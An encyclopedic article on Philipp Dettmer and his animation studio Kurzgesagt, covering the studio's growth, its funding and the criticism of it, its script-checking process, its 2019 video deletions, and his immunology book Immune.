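# Philipp Dettmer, founder and head writer of Kurzgesagt – In a Nutshell

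## Education, the founding of the studio in 2013 and its growth

Philipp Dettmer is a German designer and writer who founded the Munich animation studio Kurzgesagt (German for "in a nutshell") in 2013. The studio makes short animated films about science, technology, history and philosophy and publishes them free on YouTube. In late 2026 its original English-language channel, Kurzgesagt – In a Nutshell, had about 25.8 million subscribers and just over four billion views. Dettmer also wrote *Immune* (2021), a popular book about the immune system.

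### Training and the first films

Dettmer lists the dates of his education on his website, under *About Philipp*. He dropped out of high school in 2002 and got his school-leaving certificate in 2006, with "a lot of help from a very supportive teacher". In 2007 he completed his civilian service, which young German men could then do instead of military service. He graduated in communication design from the Munich University of Applied Sciences in 2013.

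Kurzgesagt emphasizes one of Dettmer's teachers when it describes its origins. In *How We Make Money on YouTube with 20M Subs* (2023), a video for the channel's tenth anniversary, the narrator says that Dettmer thought learning was useless until a teacher at a school for dropouts used a story to show him how subjects connect. The studio tries to give viewers the same experience with its videos.

Dettmer spent part of the six years between his civilian service and his degree studying history. According to *Philipp Dettmer*, his author page at Penguin Random House, he studied history and information design, with a focus on infographics. Information design is the craft of presenting facts and data visually so that people can understand them. *The explainer Philipp Dettmer*, a profile published in the Swiss research magazine *Horizons* when he was 29, reports that he began with history and then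 switched to design. He lists no degree in history, so he probably did not finish that course.

The channel grew out of Dettmer's degree work. The Offspring Podcast's *Kurzgesagt and Visual Science ft. Philipp Dettmer*, an interview from shortly before *Immune* came out, traces the studio to an explanatory animation for his bachelor's thesis. Bird in Flight's *Kurzgesagt*, an early magazine profile of the studio, also describes his first educational animation as graduation work. It is less clear which film this was. The channel's first video, from July 2013, explains evolution. But the German technology blog Basic Thinking (2019), writing about Dettmer's first upload, quotes him as saying that he had simply wanted to make a perfect video and had thought of explaining the solar system.

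Dettmer started the studio with others. Bird in Flight names Stephan Rether, whom he met around the time of his graduation, as co-founder, and the *Horizons* profile includes Rether in the group of designers who chose the name Kurzgesagt. The studio's team page, *A little about us*, lists only Dettmer as founder and includes Rether among its "friends" as a motion designer. The group's YouTube models included the history series *Crash Course World History* and the channels CGP Grey and Vsauce. They chose the name spontaneously for what they meant to be a private channel, without considering people who could not pronounce it. They added "In a Nutshell" when viewers arrived from the United States and England.

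### From spare-time project to company

The channel's first success was a video about fracking, the extraction of gas and oil by fracturing rock. It reached a million views in 2013. Dettmer told YouTube, in remarks that Basic Thinking reprinted, that he had not been prepared for that many views and that he then realized what such videos could do.

According to the studio, Dettmer and a few university friends worked for clients during the day and on the videos at night, 80 to 100 hours a week, and the channel cost them money for the first few years. By 2015 it had five million views a month, but Dettmer still told *Horizons* that "we couldn't ever live from this". The videos did advertise the designers' commercial work, and attracted clients such as Dell, Adidas and the European Union. Universities in the German-speaking countries showed little interest. Dettmer thought the United States and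 England were much further along in accepting entertaining presentations of serious subjects.

According to the anniversary video, the turning point came in 2015, when the channel broke even and then made a profit. Views had grown, sponsors had appeared, and viewers had begun to contribute through Patreon, a website for regular payments to artists and other creators. The founders, by then exhausted, hired their first full-time staff and set up a company. None of them had run a business before, and they had no plan to become big. Kurzgesagt's *Privacy Policy* gives the company's legal name as "In a nutshell – kurzgesagt GmbH" (a GmbH is a German limited company).

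Kurzgesagt still grew quickly. After about two years, it had 15 staff and two million subscribers, according to Bird in Flight. On 28 October 2019 it became the first German channel to pass ten million subscribers, with a staff of 30. The next largest German channels, one for experiments and one for football, had 8.3 and 8 million. Kurzgesagt's audience was still modest by international standards. It was not among YouTube's top 50 channels, and the largest, that of the Indian music label T-Series, had 116 million subscribers.

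Language explains much of the channel's lead over other German channels. The team first published its videos in both German and English, then concentrated on English. By 2019 only a tenth of the views came from German-speaking countries, while 40% of the subscribers lived in the United States. The separate German channel, Dinge Erklärt – Kurzgesagt ("things explained"), had about 737,000 subscribers at the time. According to a survey of educational channels by TÜV NORD, a German inspection company, the studio had revived its German channel with support from funk, the online network of the public broadcasters ARD and ZDF. Spanish, French, Portuguese, Arabic, Hindi, Japanese and Korean versions followed. Steve Taylor, a voice actor and journalist, has narrated the English videos since the first one.

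Around the time of Dettmer's book, the studio reached 15 million subscribers and a staff of more than 40, helped by a coronavirus video that became its most watched. By the spring of 2023 it had 20 million subscribers, about 70 people and offices in Munich and Berlin. Growth has since slowed. The channel went from ten million to 20 million subscribers in less than three and a half years, then added fewer than six million in roughly the next three and a half. In June 2026 it ranked about 270th in the world.

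Kurzgesagt has sold merchandise since 2016. The studio also developed *Star Birds*, a computer game about mining asteroids, with Toukana Interactive, the makers of the game *Dorfromantik*. An early version went on sale in September 2025. In February 2026 the studio opened a second English-language channel, Nightshift – Kurzgesagt After Dark, for strange and unsettling episodes from history.

As the company grew, the post of chief executive passed from Dettmer to Peter Berger, but Dettmer remains in the management. His own website describes him as "founder, CEO and head writer", but that text dates from when the channel had 15 million subscribers. The studio's team page now lists him as "Founder & Managing Director" and Berger as "Chief Executive Officer". Some reference works list Berger as managing director. These titles can both be correct, because a GmbH can have more than one managing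 director.

### Who paid

The videos had no outside funding in the first years. In November 2015 the Gates Foundation committed $570,000 to the studio through its policy and advocacy division. The grant's purpose was to "advocate and communicate" for more and better funding of global health research, according to Gates Foundation's *Kurzgesagt* (2015), the entry in the foundation's public list of grants.

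In September 2017, funk began to support the German channel with public money. This support lasted until the channel left funk, a move the studio announced in January 2023.

Much larger sums came from Open Philanthropy, a US grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna. It has close ties to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or effort. Many of them give great weight to the distant future. Open Philanthropy's *Kurzgesagt* describes a first contract to make videos on such topics and translate existing ones. Open Philanthropy's *Kurzgesagt* (2022) covers a second contract, for short videos on platforms such as TikTok. Open Philanthropy later added a third.

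| Funder | Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gates Foundation | November 2015, for 49 months | $570,000 | Advocacy for global health research |
| Open Philanthropy | December 2021, for two years | €2,413,800 | Videos on effective altruism and the long-run future; translation |
| Open Philanthropy | March 2022 | €2,658,344 | Short videos for TikTok and YouTube Shorts, some on the same topics |
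| Open Philanthropy | After March 2022 | €1,600,000 | Videos on effective altruism and the long-run future |

The second contract is sometimes reported as €2.97 million, which is the dollar amount ($2,978,000) with the wrong currency sign. The three contracts total about €6.7 million, more than ten times the 2015 Gates grant.

Smaller sponsors include the John Templeton Foundation, the European Union, the International Committee of the Red Cross and the UN's environment programme. On its page for prospective partners, *Let's create together!*, Kurzgesagt invites organisations to become credited sponsors by paying a video's production costs.

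### The accusation of December 2022 and the studio's reply

In December 2022 a YouTube creator known as The Hated One published a video accusing Kurzgesagt of making propaganda for billionaires. In the video's description, the creator estimated that Kurzgesagt had received $7 million from "billionaire funds", twice the $3.5 million it had received from Patreon supporters in its whole history. The $7 million estimate is roughly right, since the Gates grant and the first two Open Philanthropy contracts, all cited in the description, add up to $6.2 million.

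A second charge is that billionaires drove the studio's growth. In *How Kurzgesagt Cooks #Propaganda For Billionaires*, a social media post that repeats the video's claims, saiv46 says that billionaires lined up as soon as the studio became a company and turned it from a firm of five employees into one with dozens. The Gates grant did arrive the year the channel broke even. But it came to about $140,000 a year, enough for a few salaries, and the studio already had 30 employees and ten million subscribers two years before its first contract with Open Philanthropy. Billionaires' money may well have paid for some of the later expansion from 40 people to 70, but it cannot account for the channel's rise.

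The more serious evidence concerns what viewers saw. *How the Gates Foundation and Kurzgesagt Provide Propaganda for a Curious Internet*, a hostile Daily Tidings article that retells the accusation, uses as its main example a 2016 video about parasitic diseases, sponsored by the Gates Foundation. The video praised drug companies for giving medicines away but, according to the article, did not mention that the industry had long neglected these diseases because there was little profit in them. The article also objects that the scripts rely on Our World in Data, a statistics website that also has Gates funding, and that the studio disclosed its sponsors only in the last seconds of a video or in the description below it. Daily Tidings is a weak source and careless with its claims. It treats the 49 months of the Gates grant as an obligation to produce videos for that long, but the foundation gives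 the figure only as the grant's duration.

Even if the example is accurate, the foundation's money may not have made the script more favourable to the drug industry, because the foundation may have chosen a studio that already shared its views. Kurzgesagt says openly that it wants to encourage "a science-based, humanist and optimistic worldview", and a story about defeating disease through medicine and philanthropy fits that outlook with or without a sponsor. Telling the two explanations apart would require comparing sponsored videos with unsponsored ones on similar subjects, or drafts from before and after a sponsor came in, and the accusers offer neither comparison.

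Kurzgesagt answered on Reddit on 23 January 2023 that 65% of its income from 2020 to 2022 had come from viewers and 24% from commercial sponsors, institutional sponsors and grants. It also said that it did its research in-house and that every contract it had signed ruled out editorial influence. The anniversary video in March gave figures for a longer period. According to Video Highlight's *How We Make Money on YouTube with 20M Subs*, a machine-made summary of that video, 40% of revenue over eight years came from the shop, 13% from YouTube advertising, 9% from Patreon, 5% from Open Philanthropy, about 3% from Gates organisations and 2% from other institutions.

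Part of the charge fails because the accuser compared the funders with Patreon alone and left out the shop, which brought in more than four times as much as Patreon. With this spread of income, the studio could lose any one of its institutional sponsors and survive.

On the other hand, the studio defines income "from viewers" broadly, counting YouTube advertising revenue, which advertisers pay. Without that revenue, the viewers' share over the eight years falls from 62% to 49%. The 24% for sponsors and grants is hard to interpret because it combines payments from companies that buy an advertisement at the end of a video with payments from foundations that fund a video on their own field of work. The dispute is only about the second kind of payment.

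The percentages also allow a rough check on the sums. If Patreon's 9% was worth $3.5 million, as the accuser estimated, total revenue over the eight years was about $39 million. Open Philanthropy would then have paid about $1.9 million, a third of the $5.6 million in its first two contracts, and the Gates organisations about $1.2 million, twice the 2015 grant. On these assumptions, the two funders together had paid slightly less than the Patreon supporters, and the accuser arrived at double the Patreon total by counting money the studio had not yet received. The estimate also suggests that Gates organisations paid for more than the one grant in the table. These figures depend on an outsider's estimate and rounded percentages, so they indicate only the order of magnitude.

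A breakdown of income cannot show whether sponsors influenced the videos. On that question, the studio points to its contracts, which let a sponsor propose a broad area, such as global health or climate change, but give it no say over details or conclusions. If the studio keeps to it, this clause protects the script from sponsors' influence, but not the choice of subject. The critics' best evidence of influence on that choice comes from the funders' own records, which show that Open Philanthropy paid for videos on topics relevant to effective altruism and the Gates Foundation paid for advocacy of a cause. The studio has continued to take such money, accepting a new Gates Foundation grant in 2025 to support what Kurzgesagt calls "free & independently produced videos".

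## How the videos are written, checked and corrected

Sponsors' contracts leave the details and conclusions of a video to Kurzgesagt, so a video's accuracy depends on how the studio writes and checks its scripts. As head writer, Dettmer has led that work for most of the channel's history. A head writer usually helps to choose subjects, writes some scripts, edits other writers' drafts and answers for the result. The role matters at Kurzgesagt because the illustrators, narrator and animators all work from the finished text. The narrator of *How to Make a Kurzgesagt Video in 1200 Hours* (2020) calls writing the bottleneck and says it is very hard to speed up.

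### From question to script

A script begins with a question, sometimes from the audience. After a video about meat, for example, many viewers asked how meat affects human health. The writers did not know, so they started reading. Kurzgesagt's *Can You Trust Kurzgesagt Videos?* (2019) describes how the writers read books and scientific papers to get an overview and look for a story worth telling. They then send the first readable version to experts, who often find a flaw or point to research that contradicts it, and the writers abandon many scripts at this stage.

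The other scripts go through about a dozen drafts, according to Kurzgesagt's *Our video process*. Much of the work is cutting, since a finished script has only around 1,300 words. Most scripts take weeks or months, but some take years, and the one on loneliness took more than a year and a half. Before production starts, the writers research the topic again and show the script to experts again, preferably different ones.

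Kurzgesagt's 2025 video *AI Slop Is Killing Our Channel* gives more exact figures. Two or three people check each script in depth, using first-hand sources where they can, and one to three experts then criticise it. Checking the facts and compiling the sources takes around 100 hours per video. The studio publishes the source list with the video, but warns viewers that citing sources does not make a work accurate and suggests using the list as a starting point for their own reading.

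Most of this account comes from the studio itself, but the physicist Lucas Kreuzer, who checks scripts for Kurzgesagt as a freelancer, describes the process from outside the core team. The studio sends Kreuzer a script with specific requests, such as checking the calculations, confirming a principle on a certain page or finding a study that supports a statement. Kreuzer sends back a revised script and remains available for questions. Kreuzer thinks a checker does not need to be a top expert in the field, because a general scientific understanding is often enough to sense that something is wrong.

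Requests like these work well for catching wrong numbers and misused terms, but probably less well for catching a one-sided script, because a checker with a question about page 8 has little reason to ask what the writers left out. The outside experts and the head writer are responsible for checking that.

### From script to film

Once the script is ready, the team sketches the scenes and looks for visual metaphors. Two or three illustrators then spend eight to twelve weeks drawing about 200 panels, most of them from scratch. Steve Taylor records the narration when the illustrations are complete, and the animators use the recording for timing. Two or three animators spend another eight to ten weeks moving nearly everything on the screen by hand. The music company Epic Mountain then composes a soundtrack for the finished film.

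The studio says each video takes 1,200 hours or more in total, and Basic Thinking reported 1,000 to 2,000 hours in 2019. If the illustrators and animators worked full-time on a single video, those two steps alone would take roughly 1,300 to 2,600 hours. They probably divide their time, since the studio usually has two to four videos in production at once. Either way, illustration and animation account for most of the work, and the 100 hours of checking are about a twelfth of the 1,200. The order of the steps also matters, because an error that could be fixed in the draft by changing a sentence can take weeks to fix after the animation.

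### How much Dettmer writes

Dettmer wrote the scripts himself in the early years. Around 2015 he told *Horizons*, in *The explainer Philipp Dettmer*, that the team had no scientists but got help from a network of outside experts. Four years later he still often spent months on a script, according to Basic Thinking. By the time of his book, the Offspring Podcast described a team that included other writers and researchers, with Dettmer as head writer.

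Kurzgesagt's team page now lists two scientists, the astrophysicist Matt Caplan and the microbiologist James Gurney, as writers among its "friends". Dettmer's title there does not mention writing. He has gone from being the main author to being one of several, but it is unknown how many of the recent scripts he wrote. Even in 2015, someone else wrote most of the script that later caused the studio the most trouble.

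### "Addiction" and the deletions of 2019

That script was for "Addiction", a video from October 2015. Dettmer had read a book about drugs by the British journalist Johann Hari and emailed him, "very enthusiastically", to suggest working together. Hari then wrote most of the script, which is why it has so much in common with his TED talk. Dettmer explained this to viewers on Reddit in 2019, and Know Your Meme, an encyclopedia of internet culture, reproduces the exchange.

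According to the video, addiction comes from the circumstances of a person's life, not from the chemical pull of a drug. Its best-known evidence was Rat Park, a series of experiments that psychologist Bruce Alexander and colleagues ran at Simon Fraser University in Canada in the late 1970s. Earlier researchers had found that rats alone in small cages would take large amounts of drugs, and Alexander's group suspected that the cages were part of the reason. They kept some rats alone in standard cages and others together in a large enclosure with things to play with. The rats could choose between plain water and a morphine solution sweetened to mask its bitterness. The isolated rats drank much more of the morphine.

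The Rat Park result supports the claim that living conditions affect how much morphine rats drink. It does not show that the drug's chemistry is unimportant, and it covers only one drug and one species. Later attempts to repeat the experiments had mixed results. The video misled viewers by treating Rat Park as the key to human addiction in general.

In the 2019 video, the studio said the script had relied on a single, heavily criticized source, and that the team had neither consulted scientists nor done extra research on the papers behind the thesis. The team had simplified an idea so much that it "made a great story, but became distorting". Kurzgesagt said it should not have presented the thesis as the truth, but did not call it wrong, since some addiction professionals hold it. Hari had written both the script and its main source, which made the problem worse because he was badly placed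 to test his own work.

The studio came to regret its September 2015 video on the European refugee crisis. Someone on the team, angry at the deaths of refugee children, wrote the script in one Sunday afternoon, and the team illustrated and animated it within a week. In 2019 the studio still believed that European countries had been right to help, but it said it had insulted people and brushed aside their concerns about real problems when the debate needed a calm overview.

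Kurzgesagt deleted both videos on 3 March 2019. Together they had 31 million views, according to Clearer Thinking (2019), which praised the studio for admitting mistakes in videos that were still attracting viewers. The studio promised a new video on addiction and said it would add sources to its older videos. In 2016 the Art Libraries Society of North America had already criticised the studio for similar problems, citing emotive language and an occasional lack of credible sources and expert advice. Some viewers thought the corrections did not go far enough, because the studio stood by its video on meat, which they considered just as one-sided.

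Nine days after the deletions, a YouTuber called Coffee Break published a video, *Trust – In a Nutshell*, that questioned the studio's motives. He had emailed Dettmer critical questions about "Addiction" for a series he was making. He says that those questions prompted the deletions, and that Kurzgesagt released its confession before he could publish his criticism. The confession video does not mention him.

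Dettmer replied the same day by taking questions on Reddit, where he introduced himself as "the person responsible for every mistake we make". He also agreed to let Coffee Break publish their emails in full. In the 2019 video, the narrator says the team had been discussing what to do about the two films for a long time. The YouTuber CGP Grey reportedly supported this and said the video had been in preparation for much longer than Coffee Break assumed. According to Know Your Meme, Dettmer cooperated in the emails, though with some scepticism, and Coffee Break had not answered the last one. Coffee Break said he had been busy with another video, had no way of knowing that he should hurry and was about to reply when the studio published.

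Both accounts could be partly true. The studio may have planned the video for months, then hurried to finish it once it knew a critic was at work. Its normal production time suggests an early start, but the refugee video shows the studio could make a film in about a week. The emails cannot settle the question because they show what Dettmer told Coffee Break, not when the team began work. Coffee Break and the studio agreed that "Addiction" was poorly researched, and their dispute is about candour and credit.

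### Simplification, speed and revision

Even carefully checked videos have to simplify. Kurzgesagt defends this with the idea of "lies to children", highly simplified stories that introduce a learner to a subject. In its December 2021 video about the idea, the narrator begins by telling viewers that Kurzgesagt is lying to them. The defence works when viewers can add detail to the simplified picture later, but not when they have to unlearn the main point, as they did with "Addiction".

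The studio had much less time than usual to make its coronavirus video of March 2020, a collaboration with the statistics website Our World in Data. Roser and Ritchie (2020), in *We teamed up with Kurzgesagt to make a video*, wrote that a video usually takes many months, but that virologists and epidemiologists responded quickly to this script and the animators then worked day and night. The video had more than 13 million views within three and a half days and now has over 89 million.

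The coronavirus video simplifies the biology of infection into a story with a few characters. The virus enters cells in the lungs and makes them produce copies of it. Immune cells then attack the infected cells and, in severe cases, damage the lungs as well. According to Laughing Squid's *What Coronavirus Actually Does to the Human Body*, the narrator says that nobody knows what share of cases become severe, because many infections have gone undetected, but that the share is much higher than with flu.

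The art historian Nea Ehrlich discussed the video in *Viral Imagery* (2020), an article in the journal *Visual Resources* about animated images of the pandemic. Ehrlich called it "an example of an aesthetically compelling explanation" of how a Covid infection works and judged that its fantastical images made the message easier to understand, but did not test this with viewers. Ehrlich also argued that animation in general suits the subject because it can both convey information and raise questions about the nature of life.

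The team made the refugee and coronavirus videos at a similar speed, but specialists corrected only the coronavirus script. Haste alone therefore does not explain the failures of 2015, and the lack of outside criticism probably mattered more.

In July 2024 the studio released *We Need to Rethink Exercise – The Workout Paradox*. According to the video, people who exercise regularly burn few extra calories in the long run, because their bodies save energy elsewhere. Viewers objected that this was too simple. Researchers disagree about how much of the energy spent on exercise the body saves elsewhere, and viewers could easily conclude from the video that exercise has no effect on weight. The studio consulted more experts and published a revised version in September.

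The correction took about two months, compared with almost three and a half years for "Addiction", and this time the studio replaced the video instead of only removing it. But although the studio had routinely consulted experts for years by 2024, the objection still came from viewers after publication.

### What studies of viewers have measured

In the studies described here, researchers looked at how people judge the videos and what they write about them, but not at how much they learn from them. The most relevant work comes from TRESCA, an EU-funded project on trust in science communication. Kurzgesagt was a partner in the project, so its research is not fully independent.

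For TRESCA, van der Schelde, Tulin and Lee ran a survey experiment with UK respondents. They split a Kurzgesagt video about responsibility for climate change into three chapters and made several versions, changing the narrator's gender or parts of the text. After a chapter, respondents rated how trustworthy, reliable, engaging and entertaining it was. The summary of the experiment does not include the number of respondents.

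The ratings were high. People who found the video entertaining were more likely to find it trustworthy, but this correlation does not show that making a video more entertaining would increase trust. Those who thought it technically well made judged the video and the narrator more favourably. Respondents who believed the video aimed to blame someone trusted it less. Uncertain wording, such as ranges instead of exact numbers, did not significantly reduce trust overall, though it did among people who doubted climate change. Many respondents did not notice or remember the changes, which weakens the comparison between versions.

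If polish does raise trust, it can do so whether or not the content is correct. Jason Pridmore, one of the project's coordinators, told CORDIS, the EU's research information service, that the team had not expected production quality to matter so much, and that well-made misinformation could benefit from it too. "Addiction" fits this worry, since it was among the channel's most successful videos and many people loved it.

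*We Lied to You... and We'll Do It Again*, a study by members of TRESCA, analysed the 50 most-liked comments under the 2021 video on simplification. Many praised or thanked the studio, and some said the channel had influenced their lives or careers. The most-liked comments under a popular video are likely to come from fans, so they are weak evidence of what the average viewer thinks. Cottrell (2022), in *A Multilingual Analysis of YouTube Comments on Science Communication Videos*, used software to measure the sentiment of comments on two videos, about meat and dairy, in English, Spanish and German.

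Dubovi and Tabak (2020) examined how people build knowledge together in YouTube comments. According to a summary by Intellum, a company that sells training software, they suggest that such discussions can support informal learning. But the study does not measure what viewers learn from the channel. Commenters are only a small and unusual part of an audience, and a good discussion does not show what someone understood from the video. To measure that, researchers would have to test people's knowledge before and after a video and compare the results with those of a group that had not seen it.

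### Optimistic nihilism

Fact-checkers can do little with the channel's videos that express a philosophy, the best known of which is *Optimistic Nihilism* (2017). Dettmer discussed the outlook under that name in a 2024 interview with Forbes, but in the video the narrator makes the argument on the studio's behalf.

The video starts from the size and age of the universe. Human life is very short compared with the age of the universe, which has no purpose that anyone can discover. Most people find this frightening, but the narrator draws a hopeful conclusion. If this life is all that people experience, it is what matters to them, and their failures and embarrassments will eventually count for nothing. If the universe supplies no principles, "the only principles relevant are the ones we decide on". People are free to enjoy their lives, and they do even better if they improve the lives of others.

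Lauren Cook objects to the videos on religious grounds in an October 2026 review for Plugged In, a media guide published by the Christian organisation Focus on the Family. Cook praises the studio's source lists and its aim of making science accessible, but writes that its outlook "bears very little resemblance to biblical truth" and "bleeds into nearly every video". Cook says the videos leave no room for a higher power and treat the idea of one as primitive whenever it comes up.

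Cook's first point depends on whether God exists and gives life a purpose. A Christian who believes this will reject the argument's first step, and scientific evidence about the age of the universe won't change that. The second point is about the videos, and "nearly every" seems too strong for a channel that mostly explains things like black holes and immune cells. A writer can explain a cell without mentioning God and without denying that God exists. Still, the studio openly takes a humanist outlook and has promised to label its opinions as such. Religious viewers can fairly expect it to do so when a script moves from how the universe works to what a human life is for.

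## The book "Immune"

Dettmer says he wrote *Immune: A Journey into the Mysterious System That Keeps You Alive* (2021) because of the limits of video. Kurzgesagt's scripts are too short to explain how the many parts of the immune system work together. In *Imun*, the Romanian edition, Dettmer (2023) writes that some of the channel's most successful videos were about the immune system, but it always bothered him that he could not explore the subject in the depth it deserved.

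### Origin and publication

Dettmer became interested in the immune system at university, more than a decade before the book, when he needed a topic for a semester project. He bought a pile of immunology books and found that every explanation led to more mechanisms and more exceptions. The project was due to end in the spring but took him until winter. The studio returned to the subject in an early video, *Why You Are Still Alive*, which the Information is Beautiful Awards credit to Dettmer, Rether and three others. The description there already compares the immune system to "a powerful army of cells". The subject became personal when Dettmer had a severe allergic reaction and, at 32, cancer. He writes that knowing what his cells were doing made being ill less frightening.

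Dettmer first worked on the book for himself. When he looked for a publisher, "nobody was interested", he told the health journalist Angela Haupt in *Philipp Dettmer talks about his book Immune*, an interview for The Washington Post. When the pandemic began in 2020, he contacted an agent, and about two weeks later he had a contract. The Romanian publisher says that the pandemic and his cancer inspired the book, but by Dettmer's account he had already started it when the pandemic made a publisher interested.

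Random House in the United States and Hodder & Stoughton in Britain published *Immune* on 2 November 2021. The book has 368 pages and illustrations by Philip Laibacher, Kurzgesagt's creative director. Steve Taylor reads the audiobook. Dettmer could advertise the book to Kurzgesagt's viewers, an audience few first-time authors have. The description of the channel's video *How The Immune System ACTUALLY Works*, released in August 2021, opens with a preorder link.

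The book had sold 100,800 copies in the United States by the end of January 2022, according to NPD BookScan sales figures that Haupt cites. Its British publisher, Hachette, describes it as a Sunday Times and New York Times bestseller on its page *Immune*. In October 2026, an adviser at Estonia's National Library recommended the Estonian translation as possibly one of the year's best popular science books, according to Daily Baltic's *Sinijärv recommends books on immunity and Dutch crime fiction* (2026).

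### The order of the book

*Immune* has 45 short chapters in four parts. The first part explains what the immune system is and what it has to protect. The second follows bacteria into a cut in the skin, and the third follows a flu virus into the lungs and ends with immune memory and vaccines. The last part is about how the immune system fails in HIV, allergies, autoimmune diseases (in which it attacks the body's own tissue) and cancer. It also has chapters on "boosting" the immune system, stress and the coronavirus.

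This order lets Dettmer start with the simpler threat, bacteria, which mostly live outside the body's cells, where immune cells can reach them. Viruses multiply inside cells and require further defences. He also deliberately follows dense chapters with lighter ones and regularly stops to summarise.

### An infected wound, step by step

The cut takes up most of the second part, and Dettmer introduces each type of cell at the point where it joins the response.

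The skin is the first obstacle. Its outer layer consists of dead cells that the body constantly sheds and replaces, and few microbes can get through it. Dettmer calls the skin a "border wall" and a desert kingdom. Harmless bacteria also live all over the skin, making it harder for dangerous ones to settle.

Bacteria that enter through the cut meet macrophages, large cells that live in the tissue and swallow and digest microbes. Macrophages also release cytokines, small proteins that carry signals between cells. Some of these signals attract neutrophils, short-lived white blood cells that the body makes at around 100 billion a day. Neutrophils also swallow bacteria, but they release toxic chemicals that damage healthy cells nearby. Some expel their own DNA as a net that traps and kills microbes.

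Dettmer compares the macrophage to a black rhino and the neutrophil to "a chimp on coke with a bad temper and a machine gun". The chimp comparison memorably explains why neutrophils are dangerous to the body they protect, although chemical signals, not temper, trigger and restrain them. The rhino comparison leaves out the macrophage's less dramatic work of clearing away dead cells and helping wounds heal.

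Meanwhile, cytokines and substances from damaged cells widen the small blood vessels around the cut and make them leak. This causes the redness, heat, swelling and pain of inflammation. The leaking fluid brings in more cells and the complement system, a group of more than 30 proteins that stick to microbes, mark them for other cells and punch holes in some of them. Dettmer compares these proteins to free-floating land mines.

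Everything described so far belongs to the innate immune system, which is ready from birth and responds to features that many microbes share. It can deal with most small wounds alone, according to a passage from the book that a reader quotes on the Goodreads review page for *Immuun*.

If the infection continues, the adaptive immune system, which produces a response to one particular microbe, has to help. To activate it, dendritic cells take up material from the wound and carry it through the lymphatic vessels to a lymph node, a small bean-shaped organ where immune cells gather. The dendritic cells display antigens, which are pieces of a microbe that immune cells can recognise, on surface molecules called MHC class II. Dettmer compares the molecule to a hot dog bun and the antigen to the hot dog.

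The dendritic cell has to meet a T cell whose receptors match the antigen. T cells are white blood cells, and each one carries receptors of a single shape. Dettmer describes the vessels as superhighways and the lymph nodes as big cities, which makes the journey easy to picture but suggests that someone planned it. In fact, the dendritic cell finds a match by chance, touching one T cell after another.

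A match is possible because the body makes T cells with an enormous variety of receptors before it encounters any microbe. Dettmer calls this variety the largest library in the universe. Developing T cells produce it by shuffling segments of their genes at random, and most of the resulting receptors will never encounter their antigen.

The book describes the thymus, an organ in the chest where T cells mature, as a "murder university". This is the most misleading of these metaphors, because the cells do not learn anything there and the thymus only selects those that already work. Cells whose receptors cannot bind to the body's MHC molecules die, and so do most of those that react strongly to the body's own material.

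A T cell that finds its antigen multiplies for several days. Some of its descendants, called helper T cells, travel to the wound and make the macrophages there more effective. Others stay in the lymph node and help B cells, which are white blood cells that can bind an antigen without a dendritic cell. To respond fully, a B cell usually needs a helper T cell that recognises part of the same microbe. This double check makes an attack on the body's own tissue less likely.

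Activated B cells multiply, and small mutations change their receptors. The cells that bind best to the antigen survive, and many of them turn into plasma cells, which release antibodies. An antibody is a Y-shaped protein, essentially a free-floating B cell receptor. Dettmer calls B cells weapon factories and antibodies sniper rifles. The rifle comparison conveys how specific an antibody is, but not how it works. Antibodies drift until they bump into something they fit, and most of them block the microbe or mark it for macrophages and complement rather than killing it themselves.

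Most of these cells die when the infection is over. Some T cells, B cells and plasma cells survive for years, and immunologists call this memory. If the same bacteria return, the body already has many matching cells and can respond within days or even hours. Dettmer explains memory at the end of the third part so that he can go straight on to vaccines, which create memory cells without the disease.

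The book also defines the enemies in its war story by separating "self" from "other". In an excerpt from the first chapter at LibraryAware, Dettmer writes that the body must attack anything foreign that is not on "a very exclusive guest list". Immunologists have used the terms "self" and "nonself" since the 1940s, but Pradeu (2019), in *Immunology and individuality*, asks whether they should keep or revise them. A healthy immune system mostly tolerates food and gut bacteria, although both are foreign. The guest list allows for such exceptions but does not explain them. Dettmer qualifies this distinction in the same chapter, writing that telling self from other is only a means to the immune system's real goal of homeostasis, a stable balance between all the cells of the body.

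### The argument against "boosting"

The book's best-known argument also rests on balance. Many companies sell products that supposedly boost the immune system, and Dettmer calls boosting "a horrible idea". The immune system has many parts that activate and restrain one another, so it has no single strength that a pill could raise. Making the whole system more aggressive would do harm. Allergies and autoimmune diseases are examples of immune responses that are too strong or have the wrong target. Dettmer told Haupt that people should want "a calm immune system" that reacts with the right amount of force.

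Kurzgesagt's *Immune Book Sources*, the studio's reference list for the book, includes three papers about a 2006 drug trial in London. Researchers gave six healthy men TGN1412, an experimental antibody that activates T cells without the usual second signal from an antigen. Within hours, the men's T cells released a flood of cytokines, and all six became critically ill. They survived, but they suffered organ failure, and one lost fingers and toes.

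The trial shows that a powerful drug can make an immune response dangerous, but it is not evidence that vitamin pills are dangerous, and Dettmer does not claim they are. According to a reader's summary on Goodreads, he thinks nothing people can legally buy would boost the immune system, so buyers mainly risk wasting their money.

Scott Carney, a journalist who has written books about training the body with cold and other stresses, points out in his Goodreads review that Dettmer contradicts himself in this chapter. Dettmer dismisses boosting, then writes on the next page that "working out also directly boosts your immune system". Carney is right about the wording, and there are other signs of confusion. In the introduction to the Romanian edition, Dettmer promises readers that they will learn how to strengthen their immune system. The Library Journal review at LibraryAware lists "ways to boost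 immunity" among the book's topics.

The contradiction in Dettmer's argument disappears if "boost" can mean either helping the immune system work normally or pushing it beyond normal. Exercise, sleep and not smoking may do the first. Vaccines differ from both because they prepare the body for one microbe without making the immune system more aggressive in general. Dettmer's argument is sound once these meanings are separated, but he should have used another word for the effect of exercise.

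Dettmer's military language may also undermine his advice not to want a stronger immune system. The philosopher Melinda Fagan argues that talk of boosting easily leads to the belief that vaccines are a poor substitute for a naturally strong immune system, and that images of defence and strength support such misconceptions. Describing the immune system as an army makes a stronger one sound better, and *Immune* does this for hundreds of pages before the chapter that gives the advice.

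### Advisers, reviews and objections

Dettmer introduces himself in the book as a science communicator and "immune system enthusiast", not an immunologist. His expert advisers included James Gurney, the microbiologist among the studio's writers, and two immunologists, Thomas Brocker of the University of Munich and Maristela Martins de Camargo of the University of São Paulo. The two immunologists gave the book the kind of specialist criticism that "Addiction" never had. The sources listed for all four parts include the standard textbook *Janeway's Immunobiology*.

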